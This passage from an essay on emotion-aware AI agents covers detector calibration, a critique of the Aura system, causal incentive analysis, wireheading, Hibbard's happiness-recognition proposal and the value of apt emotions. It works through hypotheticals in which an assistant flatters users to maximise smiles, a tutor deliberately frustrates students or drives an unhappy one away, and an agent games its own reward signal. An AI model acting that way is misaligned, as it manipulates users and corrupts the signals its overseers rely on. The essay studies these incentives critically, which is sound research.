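The models did better than people because they found more of the emotions each post's writer had chosen, 50% against 29% for the better group of people. They were no more precise than people, and about 60% of the emotions they named were ones the writer hadn't chosen. Choosing from 28 labels is hard, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The writers were also asked which emotions their post expressed, which isn't quite the same as what they felt when writing it.

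Training a detector to match observers more closely improves its predictions of what students say they feel only up to a point. Suppose 50% of the students whom observers call frustrated say they are frustrated, as do 20% of the other students. A detector assigns a 90% probability that an observer would call a particular student frustrated, and there is no other evidence about her feelings. The probability that she would say she is frustrated is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. Even if the detector predicted observers perfectly, this probability would never exceed 0.5.

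### Differences between groups of people

The evidence is mixed on whether facial expressions mean the same thing across cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 kinds of facial expression were especially similar in meaning across cultures. However, Barrett and colleagues describe work in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. Both findings concern what people think a face means, which may differ from what the person making it feels.

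People also differ in how strongly they show an emotion. Cowen and colleagues found that expressions of many emotions, including joy and disgust, were much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe. A model fitted to one country's faces did worse on the other's, but it did much better once the researchers put the expressions from each country on the same scale. The Japanese sample had only 61 participants, and American raters judged their faces, so some of the difference may come from the raters.

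Suppose that in one group of students the arithmetic tutor's detector fires half as often, for 40% of frustrated students and 10% of calm ones. When it fires, the probability of frustration is still 0.63. When it doesn't, the probability is 0.22 rather than 0.10, which is still below 1/3, so waiting remains the best action. Correcting the tutor's probabilities would therefore not change what it does. But the tutor misses 60% of the frustrated students in this group instead of 20%, and its average utility falls from −1.64 to −2.32. These students need a detector that responds to smaller movements, perhaps by comparing each student's face with how it usually looks.

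### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the designer installs a second detector with the same error rates, which reads the same webcam picture and always agrees with the first. When both fire, the tutor has learned nothing from the second, so the probability of frustration should stay at 0.63. If the tutor treats them as independent, it multiplies the rates for both:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8^2}{0.3 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.192}{0.220} \approx 0.87$$

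This mistake does not change the choice between a hint and waiting, because 0.63 and 0.87 are both above 1/3. Suppose the tutor can also stop the lesson and call a teacher, which has a utility of −1 if the student is frustrated and −8 if she is calm. This is 1 better than a hint if she is frustrated and 4 worse if she is calm, so it is the better choice only when the probability of frustration is above 0.8. At 0.87, the tutor calculates an expected utility of −1.89 and calls the teacher. The true expected utility is −3.58, compared with −2.74 for a hint.

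When neither detector fires, the tutor correctly waits. Its average utility over all students is −1.96, compared with −1.64 for a tutor with one detector, so adding the second detector made the tutor worse even though there was no penalty for running it.

Agreement among language models can also lead to overconfidence. The models tested by Li and colleagues generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but they often disagreed with the people who wrote the posts. A designer who treated matching answers from five models about a message as five independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

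An agent that treats every video frame as new evidence can become overconfident. Suppose a single frame of a frown is only 1.1 times as likely from a frustrated student as from a calm one. If the student frowns for two seconds at 30 frames per second, the agent multiplies the odds of frustration by $1.1^{60}$, or about 300. If her emotion doesn't change in that time, this raises the probability of frustration from 0.3 to 0.99. But she may frown when she concentrates, in which case all 60 frames contain the same error.

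A better network has a node for the frown between frustration and the detectors, much as Conati's network has bodily expressions between emotions and sensors. More detectors or frames can then make the tutor more confident that the student is frowning, but no more confident that she is frustrated than the frown itself would justify.

### Calibration and accuracy

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted states occur. To check this, a designer can collect the cases where the tutor gave a 0.87 probability of frustration and count how many of those students were frustrated. If 63% were, the tutor should replace 0.87 with 0.63. The count should use the students' own reports, because a tutor calibrated against observers' labels only predicts what observers would say.

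Errors in the probability matter only when they change the action. In a choice between two actions, let $p$ be the true probability, $p^*$ the threshold, $B$ the benefit of acting when the student is frustrated and $C$ the cost when she is calm. If the stated probability is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is

$$(B + C)\,|p - p^*|$$

and otherwise it is zero. For the needless call to the teacher, $B + C$ is 5 and the loss is 5 × (0.8 − 0.63), or about 0.84, which is the gap between −3.58 and −2.74. An agent with several possible actions has several thresholds and so more chances to make a mistake that matters.

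Accuracy, the share of students whose emotional state the detector classifies correctly, doesn't measure overconfidence. If one detector gives the same students a 0.63 probability of frustration and another gives them 0.87, both classify the students as frustrated and are equally accurate, but only the second estimate leads the tutor to call the teacher.

A more accurate detector can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose 30% of students are frustrated. A detector that always outputs "calm" is right 70% of the time, but a tutor that relies on it always waits, for an average utility of −3. A second detector flags 95% of frustrated students and 45% of calm ones, so it is right only 67% of the time, but a tutor that gives a hint whenever a student is flagged averages −1.98. The second tutor does better because its utilities make missing a frustrated student twice as bad as giving a needless hint,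 while accuracy weights the two mistakes equally.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If 30% of students are frustrated, a tutor that assigns every student a 0.3 probability of frustration is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the frustrated students from the rest. A detector calibrated in one class also may not be calibrated in another where frustration is rarer.

### A language model that watches the reader's face

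Schuchert and Holz's Aura, from August 2026, shows how these problems arise in a working system. A webcam films the reader while a Llama-3 model writes its answer. Software examines ten frames at a time and assigns a probability to a neutral face and to each of the six emotions in the 2019 review.

Aura then has to convert these seven probabilities into readings for its four states, Engaged, Confused, Frustrated and Bored. For this it uses DAiSEE, a set of over 9,000 video clips of people in online learning, with annotations from 0 to 3 for the intensity of each state. The weight linking facial emotion $k$ to state $j$ is

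$$w_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i L_{ij}\, p_{ik}}{\sum_i p_{ik}}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the annotated intensity of state $j$ in clip $i$, and $p_{ik}$ is the software's probability for emotion $k$. This is an average intensity in which clips with more of the facial emotion count for more. If one clip has an anger probability of 0.9 and a frustration label of 1, and another has 0.1 and 3, the weight from anger to frustration is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The mapping therefore reflects annotators' labels, and any gap between those labels and what the learners felt carries over into Aura.

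Aura then smooths the readings. Each new smoothed value is normally 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest raw reading, but if the raw reading is more than 1.4 times the old smoothed value, Aura averages the two instead. For example, if smoothed frustration is 0.2 and one frame gives a raw reading of 0.6, the smoothed value jumps to 0.4. If the raw reading then returns to 0.2, the smoothed value drops only to 0.36 and then to about 0.33. Schuchert and Holz intend this to protect the system from blinks and similar glitches, but the rule gives a sudden rise more weight than an ordinary change and then lets it fade slowly.

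The system updates its belief from the smoothed reading and picks a style with the QMDP approximation. A controller can hold back a change of style. It uses one threshold for starting a style and another for leaving it, so a belief that hovers near one value doesn't cause constant switching. It also requires the evidence to persist and blocks further switches for 3 seconds after each one. The system changes style at the end of a sentence by swapping in a small set of extra weights trained for that style.

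Schuchert and Holz argue that, because of these safeguards, a false reading should cause only a temporary poor choice of style. That is plausible for a blink, but less so for a reader who frowns throughout because she is concentrating, since her frown will outlast the smoothing and the cooldown. Smoothing also spreads each frame over many later readings, so a belief that updates often will count the same expression repeatedly.

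The belief update could correct for some of this if the observation model described the face reader's real errors. But Schuchert and Holz estimated that model from their synthetic sessions, in which GPT-4o invented both the user's true state and the noisy observation of it, so it describes the errors GPT-4o imagined. The paper reports neither the accuracy nor the calibration of Aura's emotion readings. The user study could have measured both, because participants rated their own frustration, confusion, boredom and engagement after each task.

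In the study, each of the 20 participants used Aura, GPT-4o and an unmodified Llama-3. They read about distinctions such as the one between false positives and false negatives, talked to the system until they felt ready, and then classified four new examples. The learning gain is the increase in their self-rated understanding on a 7-point scale, divided by the largest increase possible, so going from 3 to 5 counts as 0.5.

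| Measure (average) | Aura | Llama-3 | GPT-4o | Aura against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interaction time (seconds)** | 73 | 100 | 93 | Significant, p < 0.001 |
| **Self-rated learning gain** | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 | Significant, p = 0.028 |
| **Correct classifications** | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.4% | Not significant |
| **Frustration** | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.04 | Not significant |
| **Confusion** | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.09 | Not significant |
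| **Boredom** | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.02 | Not significant |
| **Engagement, rated after each task** | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.43 | Not significant |
| **Engagement, rated after six tasks** | 3.45 | 2.85 | 3.45 | Significant, p < 0.05 |

The result for interaction time is the strongest. The evidence for a learning gain is weaker, because a test across all three systems found no significant difference (p = 0.167), and participants classified the examples about equally well whichever system they used. Participants also reported slightly but significantly more pleasant feelings with Aura than with Llama-3. But the paper compares the systems on 25 measures, so about one would reach significance at the 0.05 level by chance.

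Aura's advantage over GPT-4o is mostly unproven. Schuchert and Holz describe Aura's time saving as significant against both GPT-4o and Llama-3, but the follow-up test they report is against Llama-3. In the later ratings without a camera, GPT-4o did as well as Aura on engagement, the only state that Aura's reward function counts as positive. However, 11 of the 20 participants ranked Aura first, while five chose Llama-3 and four chose GPT-4o.

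None of this shows that reading faces helped. All three systems displayed text at one character every 0.05 seconds, so an answer 500 characters shorter finishes 25 seconds sooner. That is nearly the whole time difference between Aura and Llama-3, and two of Aura's five styles summarise or simplify. Schuchert and Holz say that removing any component would turn Aura back into the baseline, but they could have kept every component and changed only the input, for example by giving Aura another participant's face recordings for each person in one group. If that group had finished just as quickly, the time saved would have come from the writing styles.

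## What the agent gains by changing the emotion or its estimate

An agent's own actions can mislead it about a user's mood, as when a joke gets a polite smile from a frustrated student. Only some utility functions reward the agent for such actions, and in some cases the reward depends on whether the agent's model of how smiles relate to mood is correct.

### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose a user is stuck on a problem, and an assistant can either explain it or flatter her. Suppose also that explaining leaves 70% of users calm and flattery leaves 50% calm. If the assistant assigns a utility of 1 to a calm user and 0 to a frustrated one, explaining has an expected utility of 0.7 and flattery 0.5, so the assistant explains.

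If the assistant explains but the user's mood turns out as it would have after flattery, with everything else unchanged, expected utility drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The assistant's utility therefore depends on its effect on her mood.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of thought experiment into a definition. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some action $d$ gives

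$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes before it acts, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of following the policy. On the left, $X$ takes the value that action $d$ would have given it, while the agent's actual action determines everything that doesn't depend on $X$. In the example, $X$ is the user's mood, $d$ is flattery, and the two sides are 0.5 and 0.7.

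The incentive is "instrumental" because controlling $X$ is a means of gaining utility, so side effects don't count. For example, if an assistant's brusque style annoys every user but its utility doesn't depend on their annoyance, even indirectly, it has no incentive to annoy them.

Applying the definition requires all the probabilities, but a designer can check whether an incentive is possible from the influence diagram alone, as long as its arrows represent cause and effect. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$, meaning that some set of probabilities and utilities creates one, exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and from there to a utility. Even when such a chain exists, the set the designer chose may not create the incentive. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is.

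Their main example is a program that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the program could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, even though nobody designed it to do this.

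The test covers diagrams with one decision. A designer can still apply it to an agent that plans several steps ahead by treating the choice of a whole policy as the decision.

### Knowing a mood, responding to it and changing it

An agent may benefit from knowing a user's mood without being able to change it. In the arithmetic tutor's hint-or-wait diagram, frustration has value of information because the tutor would choose better if it knew whether the student was frustrated. Everitt and colleagues test for this by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision and checking whether the best achievable expected utility rises. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the agent would have to see the result of its choice before making it.

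An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the agent's decision. In the class where 30% of students are frustrated, the tutor gives a hint when the detector fires. A student's mood affects whether it fires, so the tutor has a response incentive on frustration. In the class where only 10% are frustrated, the tutor waits whatever the detector shows, so it has no response incentive on frustration, although knowing the student's mood for certain would still be worth 0.8. The tutor has no instrumental control incentive on the student's current frustration in either class, because no arrow runs from the decision to that oval.

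A response incentive can also exist without value of information. Everitt and colleagues describe a university program that predicts applicants' grades from their high schools. In their diagram, race affects which school an applicant attends and has no other connection to grades. Once the program has the applicant's school as an input, adding race would not improve the prediction, so race has no value of information. But if the applicant's race had been different, the school and therefore the prediction could have been different too, so the program still responds to race.

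Earlier versions of the theory also counted influence that the agent can't exert. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an "intervention incentive", which an agent has whenever it would gain from being able to set a variable as it liked. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. A tutor would likewise have an incentive on how well the student slept last night. Requiring a path from the decision to the variable excludes both cases.

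### Applying the test to each utility

| What the utility depends on | Path through the emotion | Incentive on the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Resulting emotion** | Action → later emotion → utility | Admitted |
| **Fit, one step ahead** | None | Not admitted |
| **Fit, several steps ahead** | Action → later emotion → later utility | Admitted |
| **Emotion score** | Action → emotion → sign → score → utility | Admitted, as is one on the sign |
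| **Belief** | Action → emotion → sign → belief → utility | Admitted, as is one on the sign |
| **Task alone** | Action → emotion → user's behaviour → task | Admitted if the action can affect the emotion |

When the utility depends on the resulting emotion, the designer wants the path from action through emotion to utility, because without it the agent could not try to comfort anyone. But the arrow from action to emotion represents every way of calming the user, including a good explanation, a compliment and an easier problem. The test therefore can't separate the influence the designer wanted from the influence she would have objected to.

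An agent can have an incentive to change a user's emotion even when its utility leaves emotion out. The incentive is absent in the rescue-worker simulations of Bui and colleagues because the system can't affect stress. If its mistakes could cause stress, a system that planned ahead would gain from keeping the worker calm, since calm workers give the right location. That incentive is welcome, but its direction depends on how the emotion changes people's behaviour. If anxious customers accepted the first offer they saw, a sales assistant whose utility depended only on sales would gain from making them anxious.

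### When the agent gains from stress

An agent has no incentive to change the user's mood if it looks only one step ahead and its utility depends on how well its action fits that mood. The system of Liao and colleagues is an example. In their simulation, it helped only when the user's stress was already fairly high.

An agent that plans further ahead does have a path from its action to the next emotion and from there to the next utility. Liao and colleagues don't consider what follows from this, but the arithmetic tutor's table shows that the agent can gain from stress if rescuing a stressed user pays more than leaving a calm one alone. Here is the table again, beside a version with 10 added to both utilities for a frustrated student:

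| | Calm (both versions) | Frustrated, original | Frustrated, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **Hint** | −4 | −2 | 8 |

The two versions are equivalent for a single choice, because the differences in utility between a hint and waiting are the same, and so the threshold is still 1/3. A designer might find the second version more natural, because it rewards help with a positive number.

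Suppose now that the student is calm and the next problem is hard. If the tutor leaves it in place, she has a 60% chance of becoming frustrated. Swapping it for an easier one reduces that chance to 10% but subtracts 0.5 from the tutor's utility. After the problem, the tutor will see how she feels and respond in the best way, giving a hint if she is frustrated and waiting if she is calm.

In the original version, leaving the hard problem has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 and swapping it has −0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.7, so the tutor swaps it. In the second version, leaving it has 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and swapping it has −0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.3, so the tutor lets the student get frustrated. It would do so even without the 0.5 penalty for swapping. If it could also set a very hard problem, with a penalty of 1 and a 95% chance of frustration, that option would have an expected utility of −1 + 0.95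 × 8 = 6.6, and the tutor would choose it.

What matters is the value of the best response in each state, $V_f$ for a frustrated student and $V_c$ for a calm one. An action that raises the probability of frustration by $\Delta$ changes the next step's expected utility by

$$\Delta\,(V_f - V_c)$$

In the original table, $V_f - V_c$ is −2, so the tutor gains by preventing frustration. Adding the 10 raises the difference to 8, so the tutor now gains by causing frustration. A designer who tested both tutors on single choices would find that they behave the same.

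If the system of Liao and colleagues planned ahead, it would gain from a user's stress when reducing a very stressed user's workload had a higher utility than leaving a calm user alone. The tutoring agent of Bui and colleagues receives twice as much reward for responding correctly to an unhappy student as to a happy one, so it could gain from making students unhappy if it had a way to do so.

### Explain or flatter

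An emotion score adds another way to gain utility, because the assistant can change the signs without changing the mood. Suppose that 80% of calm users and 20% of frustrated ones normally smile, and that explaining doesn't alter this. After flattery, 95% of calm users and 90% of frustrated ones smile. If the assistant's utility is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, then

$$EU(\text{explain}) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

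$$EU(\text{flatter}) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.925$$

The assistant flatters, although more users would be calm if it explained.

Flattery changes the probability of a smile both through users' moods and directly. The change in mood alone would have lowered the probability from 0.62 to 0.5, if users had kept smiling at the usual rate for each mood. The direct effect then raises it to 0.925.

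The assistant still has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood, but a very weak one. If it flattered users and they became as calm as they would after an explanation, the probability of a smile would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.935, only 0.01 higher. An assistant that can reliably make frustrated people smile gains almost nothing from calming them down. The diagram would look the same if the numbers were reversed, so a designer who finds both paths still has to estimate how much utility each one contributes.

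### The average later belief

An agent with a utility over its belief does not have the same problem if its model is correct. A smile raises its belief that the user is calm, but its model accounts for the fact that flattered people smile, so the agent discounts their smiles.

| | Chance of a smile | Belief in calm after a smile | Belief in calm after no smile | Average belief in calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
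| **Explain** | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| **Flatter** | 0.925 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After flattery, a smile is only weak evidence that the user is calm, and it raises the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.51. If the user doesn't smile, which is rare, the belief falls to 0.33. Weighted by how often each happens, the two beliefs average 0.5, which is the share of users who are calm after flattery.

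As with the tutor's quick check of a student's mood, the averages match in general, not just for these numbers. Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the predicted probability of emotional state $s$ after action $a$, before any sign arrives, and let $O(o \mid s, a)$ be the probability of sign $o$ in that state. By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing $o$ is

$$b_{a,o}(s) = \frac{O(o \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a)}{P(o \mid a)}$$

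To average this over the signs, multiply each belief by $P(o \mid a)$ and add up the results. The $P(o \mid a)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, b_{a,o}(s) = P(s \mid a) \sum_o O(o \mid s, a) = P(s \mid a)$$

The last step holds for any $O$ because the probabilities of all the signs in a given state add up to 1. An action that changes only the signs therefore doesn't change the average later belief or the expected value of a utility that is linear in that belief. The agent can raise the average belief that users are calm only by making more of them calm.

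This design nevertheless has an incentive on the smile under the graphical test. The definition involves a hypothetical case in which the assistant explains but receives the smiles that flattery would have produced, and still interprets them as smiles after an explanation. Its average belief in calm would then be about 0.86 instead of 0.7. A correct agent can't produce this increase by flattering, because its belief update accounts for the action it chose.

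Distorting the signs can even lower the agent's utility, if it has to use them later. Suppose that half of the users are frustrated, and that the assistant must then give a hint or wait, with the utilities in the original table. With the usual smile rates, it waits after a smile and gives a hint otherwise, for an expected utility of −2.2. With the rates after flattery, the probability of frustration after a smile is 0.49, above the threshold of 1/3, so the assistant gives a hint whether or not the user smiles. Its expected utility is then −3, the same as if it hadn't observed the user at all. An agent that plans ahead with a correct model therefore has a reason to avoid distorting users' expressions.

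A utility over the agent's certainty also favours honest signs. Under the entropy reward of Araya-López and colleagues, the agent's beliefs earn 0.35 on average after an explanation and about 0.01 after flattery. But the reward does not depend on which mood the agent is sure of, so an insult that left only 1% of users calm would earn at least 0.92 before the agent looked at the user's face.

### An agent that misreads flattered smiles

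The argument about average beliefs holds only if the agent knows how its own actions change the signs, and many models leave this out. In the belief update used by Hoey and colleagues and in *Aura*, the observation model depends only on the state. It could represent rates of 80% and 20%, but not that flattery changes them to 95% and 90%.

Suppose an assistant has this gap in its model. It correctly predicts that 50% of users are calm after flattery, but it interprets every smile using the usual rates. A smile then raises its belief in calm to 0.8, and no smile lowers it to 0.2. Because 92.5% of flattered users smile, its average belief in calm after flattery is

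$$0.925 \times 0.8 + 0.075 \times 0.2 = 0.755$$

After an explanation, the model is right and the average is 0.70. If the assistant learns by trial and error, and its reward for each action is its resulting belief that the user is calm, it will learn to prefer flattery. In practice this rewards smiles, because the assistant infers calm from them, and flattery has made that inference unreliable. The designer may still think the assistant's utility depends on how users feel, since the reward isn't defined in terms of smiles.

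An assistant that plans with the correct transition probabilities doesn't make this mistake, even with the same gap in its observation model. It chooses to explain because it compares the predicted moods, 70% calm with 50% calm, and not the signs. It will misread users it happens to flatter, but it doesn't expect to gain from misreading them.

This protection lasts only as long as the transition probabilities stay correct. If the assistant occasionally flatters someone and updates its estimate of flattery's effect from its own beliefs, the estimate rises from 50% to 75.5%, which is enough to make it switch. The next round raises the estimate to about 89%, and it keeps rising towards 100% because the flattered users smile 92.5% of the time, while the highest rate the model allows is 80%, for a group in which everyone is calm. The agent can detect this error only if it checks its predictions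 against how often people actually smile.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar mismatch for an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. They use "wireheading" to mean that an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. Their agent treats each reward as evidence of what its designers want. It uses one probability distribution to predict which rewards it will observe and another to infer the utility function from them.

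If the two distributions give every reward the same probability, the average later belief about the utility function equals the earlier belief, by almost the same algebra as above. The distributions differ when the agent can tamper with its sensor. Suppose a chess program has rigged its sensor to report a win. It correctly predicts that report, but then interprets it as though an honest referee had sent it. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would, so its reasoning about what its designers want gives no protection against tampering.

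They compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. If you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you know what you will see, so it would be foolish to treat it as evidence. An assistant would make the same mistake if it correctly predicted the smiles from flattery but interpreted them using the usual rates of smiling. It would expect its belief to average 0.755 and would deliberately choose flattery.

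### Machines that value recognised happiness

The idea of rewarding a machine for the happiness it recognises in people is at least as old as the first affective tutors. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that fixed laws would not control machines much more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted the machines to have emotions instead, and above all to love all humans.

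In Hibbard's plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recogniser, which outputs an emotion score, into more intelligent machines as an innate value, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done. He also proposed that machines learn to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions as values, along with measures such as health and wealth.

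In a draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used the plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the recogniser would group a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling human faces. If it did, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a drawing from a face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn the difference. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which separates an agent's motives from its means of achieving them, with one kind of network.

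Hibbard is right that a good recogniser would reject the drawings. But his charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a machine can know something that its utility function ignores. The assistant that gets utility from smiles may know that flattery leaves half its users frustrated, but it flatters them anyway because it is maximising smiles. If designers freeze the recogniser before the machine becomes more intelligent, the machine will use its extra intelligence to find things that the recogniser accepts.

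A better recogniser of smiles wouldn't solve this either, because the flattered users in the example really are smiling. A recogniser that never mistook a drawing for a face would still give flattery a score of 0.925. The recogniser would have to detect happiness itself, and a single face often isn't enough evidence for that. Polite smiles are a harder case for Hibbard's plan than smiley faces, and a much more likely one.

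Hibbard's later work bases utility on what the agent infers from the signs instead of the signs themselves. It draws on a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, the "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an agent maximising observed reward would use the box, since it could then receive the maximum reward at every step. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar that sent current to the reward centres of their brains.

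Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. He illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness matters to him, and he judges it from his mental model of them, not from what he can see or hear at that moment. In symbols, the utility of a history of actions and observations $h$ is

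$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where $q$ is the inferred model and $z$ is a possible history of its hidden states. This is an expected utility over a hidden state, much like the calculations of the tutor that explains or gives hints.

His first example has three hidden on-off variables that follow a nearly fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but then it would miss the disruptions and guess less accurately, so it leaves its observations alone. The assistant in the hint-or-wait example has the same reason not to distort users' smiles.

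Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. He notes that the reason disappears if the environment is fully predictable, because an agent that has learned the cycle no longer needs to watch. The utility function in the example is also closer to one over fit than to one over the resulting emotion. The agent is rewarded for matching the hidden variable and can't change it, so the example can't show what an agent would do if it could change people's happiness.

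The approach also depends on the agent's model of its environment. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in this model cause errors in the utility calculated from it. Such errors can be serious, as they are for the assistant that misreads flattered smiles, which also computes its utility from an inferred mood. Hibbard had suggested in 2008 that machines should constantly relearn to recognise human emotions. That would help if each round of learning brought new evidence of what people feel, but an assistant that relearns from its own beliefs only becomes more convinced that flattery works.

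Designers must also specify which part of a learned model the utility refers to. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name, photographs and state of health, to match to structures in the model, and he accepts that the match may fail. Everitt and Hutter find his argument against wireheading convincing, but they consider this difficulty a serious drawback when the goal is as vague as making humans happy. An agent that learned its model from webcams might have one variable that tracks happiness and another that tracks smiling, and a description based on photographs of cheerful people could easily match the one for smiling.

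An agent that models emotions correctly, and whose utility depends on the emotion itself rather than its estimate, can still raise its utility by acting to change the emotion. Hibbard identified part of this problem in 2001, when he warned that giving machines a single number to maximise, such as average human happiness, might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed. A tutor that reads every student's mood correctly could still do milder harm if it maximises the average. Four students with moods of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an average of 0.65, and if the tutor annoys the unhappiest one until she quits, the average rises to 0.8.

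## When a better mood is not better for the user

An agent that estimates moods correctly and raises the mood of everyone it deals with would seem to be doing its users good. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

- Pleasant feeling is good for the person who has it.
- It doesn't matter how the agent brings the feeling about.
- The user would accept this kind of influence.

Almost everyone agrees that pleasant feelings are good for a person if nothing else changes. But when an agent changes someone's mood, something else usually changes too, so the argument that a better mood is better for the user needs a stronger claim. One such claim is hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism is right, the way an agent improves a mood can matter to the user's well-being only through the pleasure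 and pain that follow.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains. Once inside, they don't remember that it is a machine. If only pleasure counted, people should want to spend their lives in it, but most don't. In a study by Dan Weijers, 84% refused. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers leaned against entering and 13% leaned towards it.

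Hedonists reply that these answers are unreliable. About a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study worried about things the story rules out, such as a malfunction. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality, but that figure is for people told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Among those told that they were really a millionaire in Monaco, 50% preferred the machine (Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). De Brigard still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence people's decisions about the machine (2025, *Reality Doesn't Matter*).

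Weijers also asked about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Of 82 people, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the questionnaire didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That is a fair complaint, but participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

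So most people seem to value something besides pleasure, but choosing reality when both lives are equally pleasant doesn't show how much they value it. That choice sacrifices no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should make it. Rowland suggests that many people value contact with reality but give pleasure more weight, which would fit both sets of answers about Boris.

A chatbot that cheers up a user leaves her in the real world, so it is closer to an "experience pill" than to the experience machine. The pill makes life feel better without changing what a person perceives. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a choice between pleasure and feelings appropriate to the situation. If about half of people would give up appropriate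 feelings, surveys alone can't show that an agent should leave those feelings in place, so it helps to look at what the feelings do.

### Anger, grief and confusion

An emotion is apt, or fitting, when the situation really is as the emotion presents it. Anger is apt if someone has wronged you, and grief is apt if you have lost someone who mattered. (This is different from utility over fit, where the agent's action suits the emotion, whether or not the emotion suits the situation.)

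Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit without good reason, and the tenant complains to an assistant. The assistant detects her anger and soothes her so well that she never asks for the money back. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that emotions determine what a person notices and investigates. They add that this makes the loss hard to detect, because someone who stops caring about something also loses the feeling that would have led her to notice.

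A hedonist can explain the tenant's loss, since the money would have bought her some pleasure later. Grief is a harder case. Suppose an assistant could end a widower's grief the day after the funeral, with no ill effects later. Many people would find that disturbing, because in grieving he recognises what he has lost, even though grief can't bring anything back. The hedonist may attribute this reaction to the same biases as before, and the answers about the pill give that reply some support.

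An apt emotion need not continue at full strength. A widower who can't eat or sleep needs relief, even if his grief is apt. And some bad moods aren't about anything. If a user is irritable because she is tired, she loses nothing when an assistant cheers her up.

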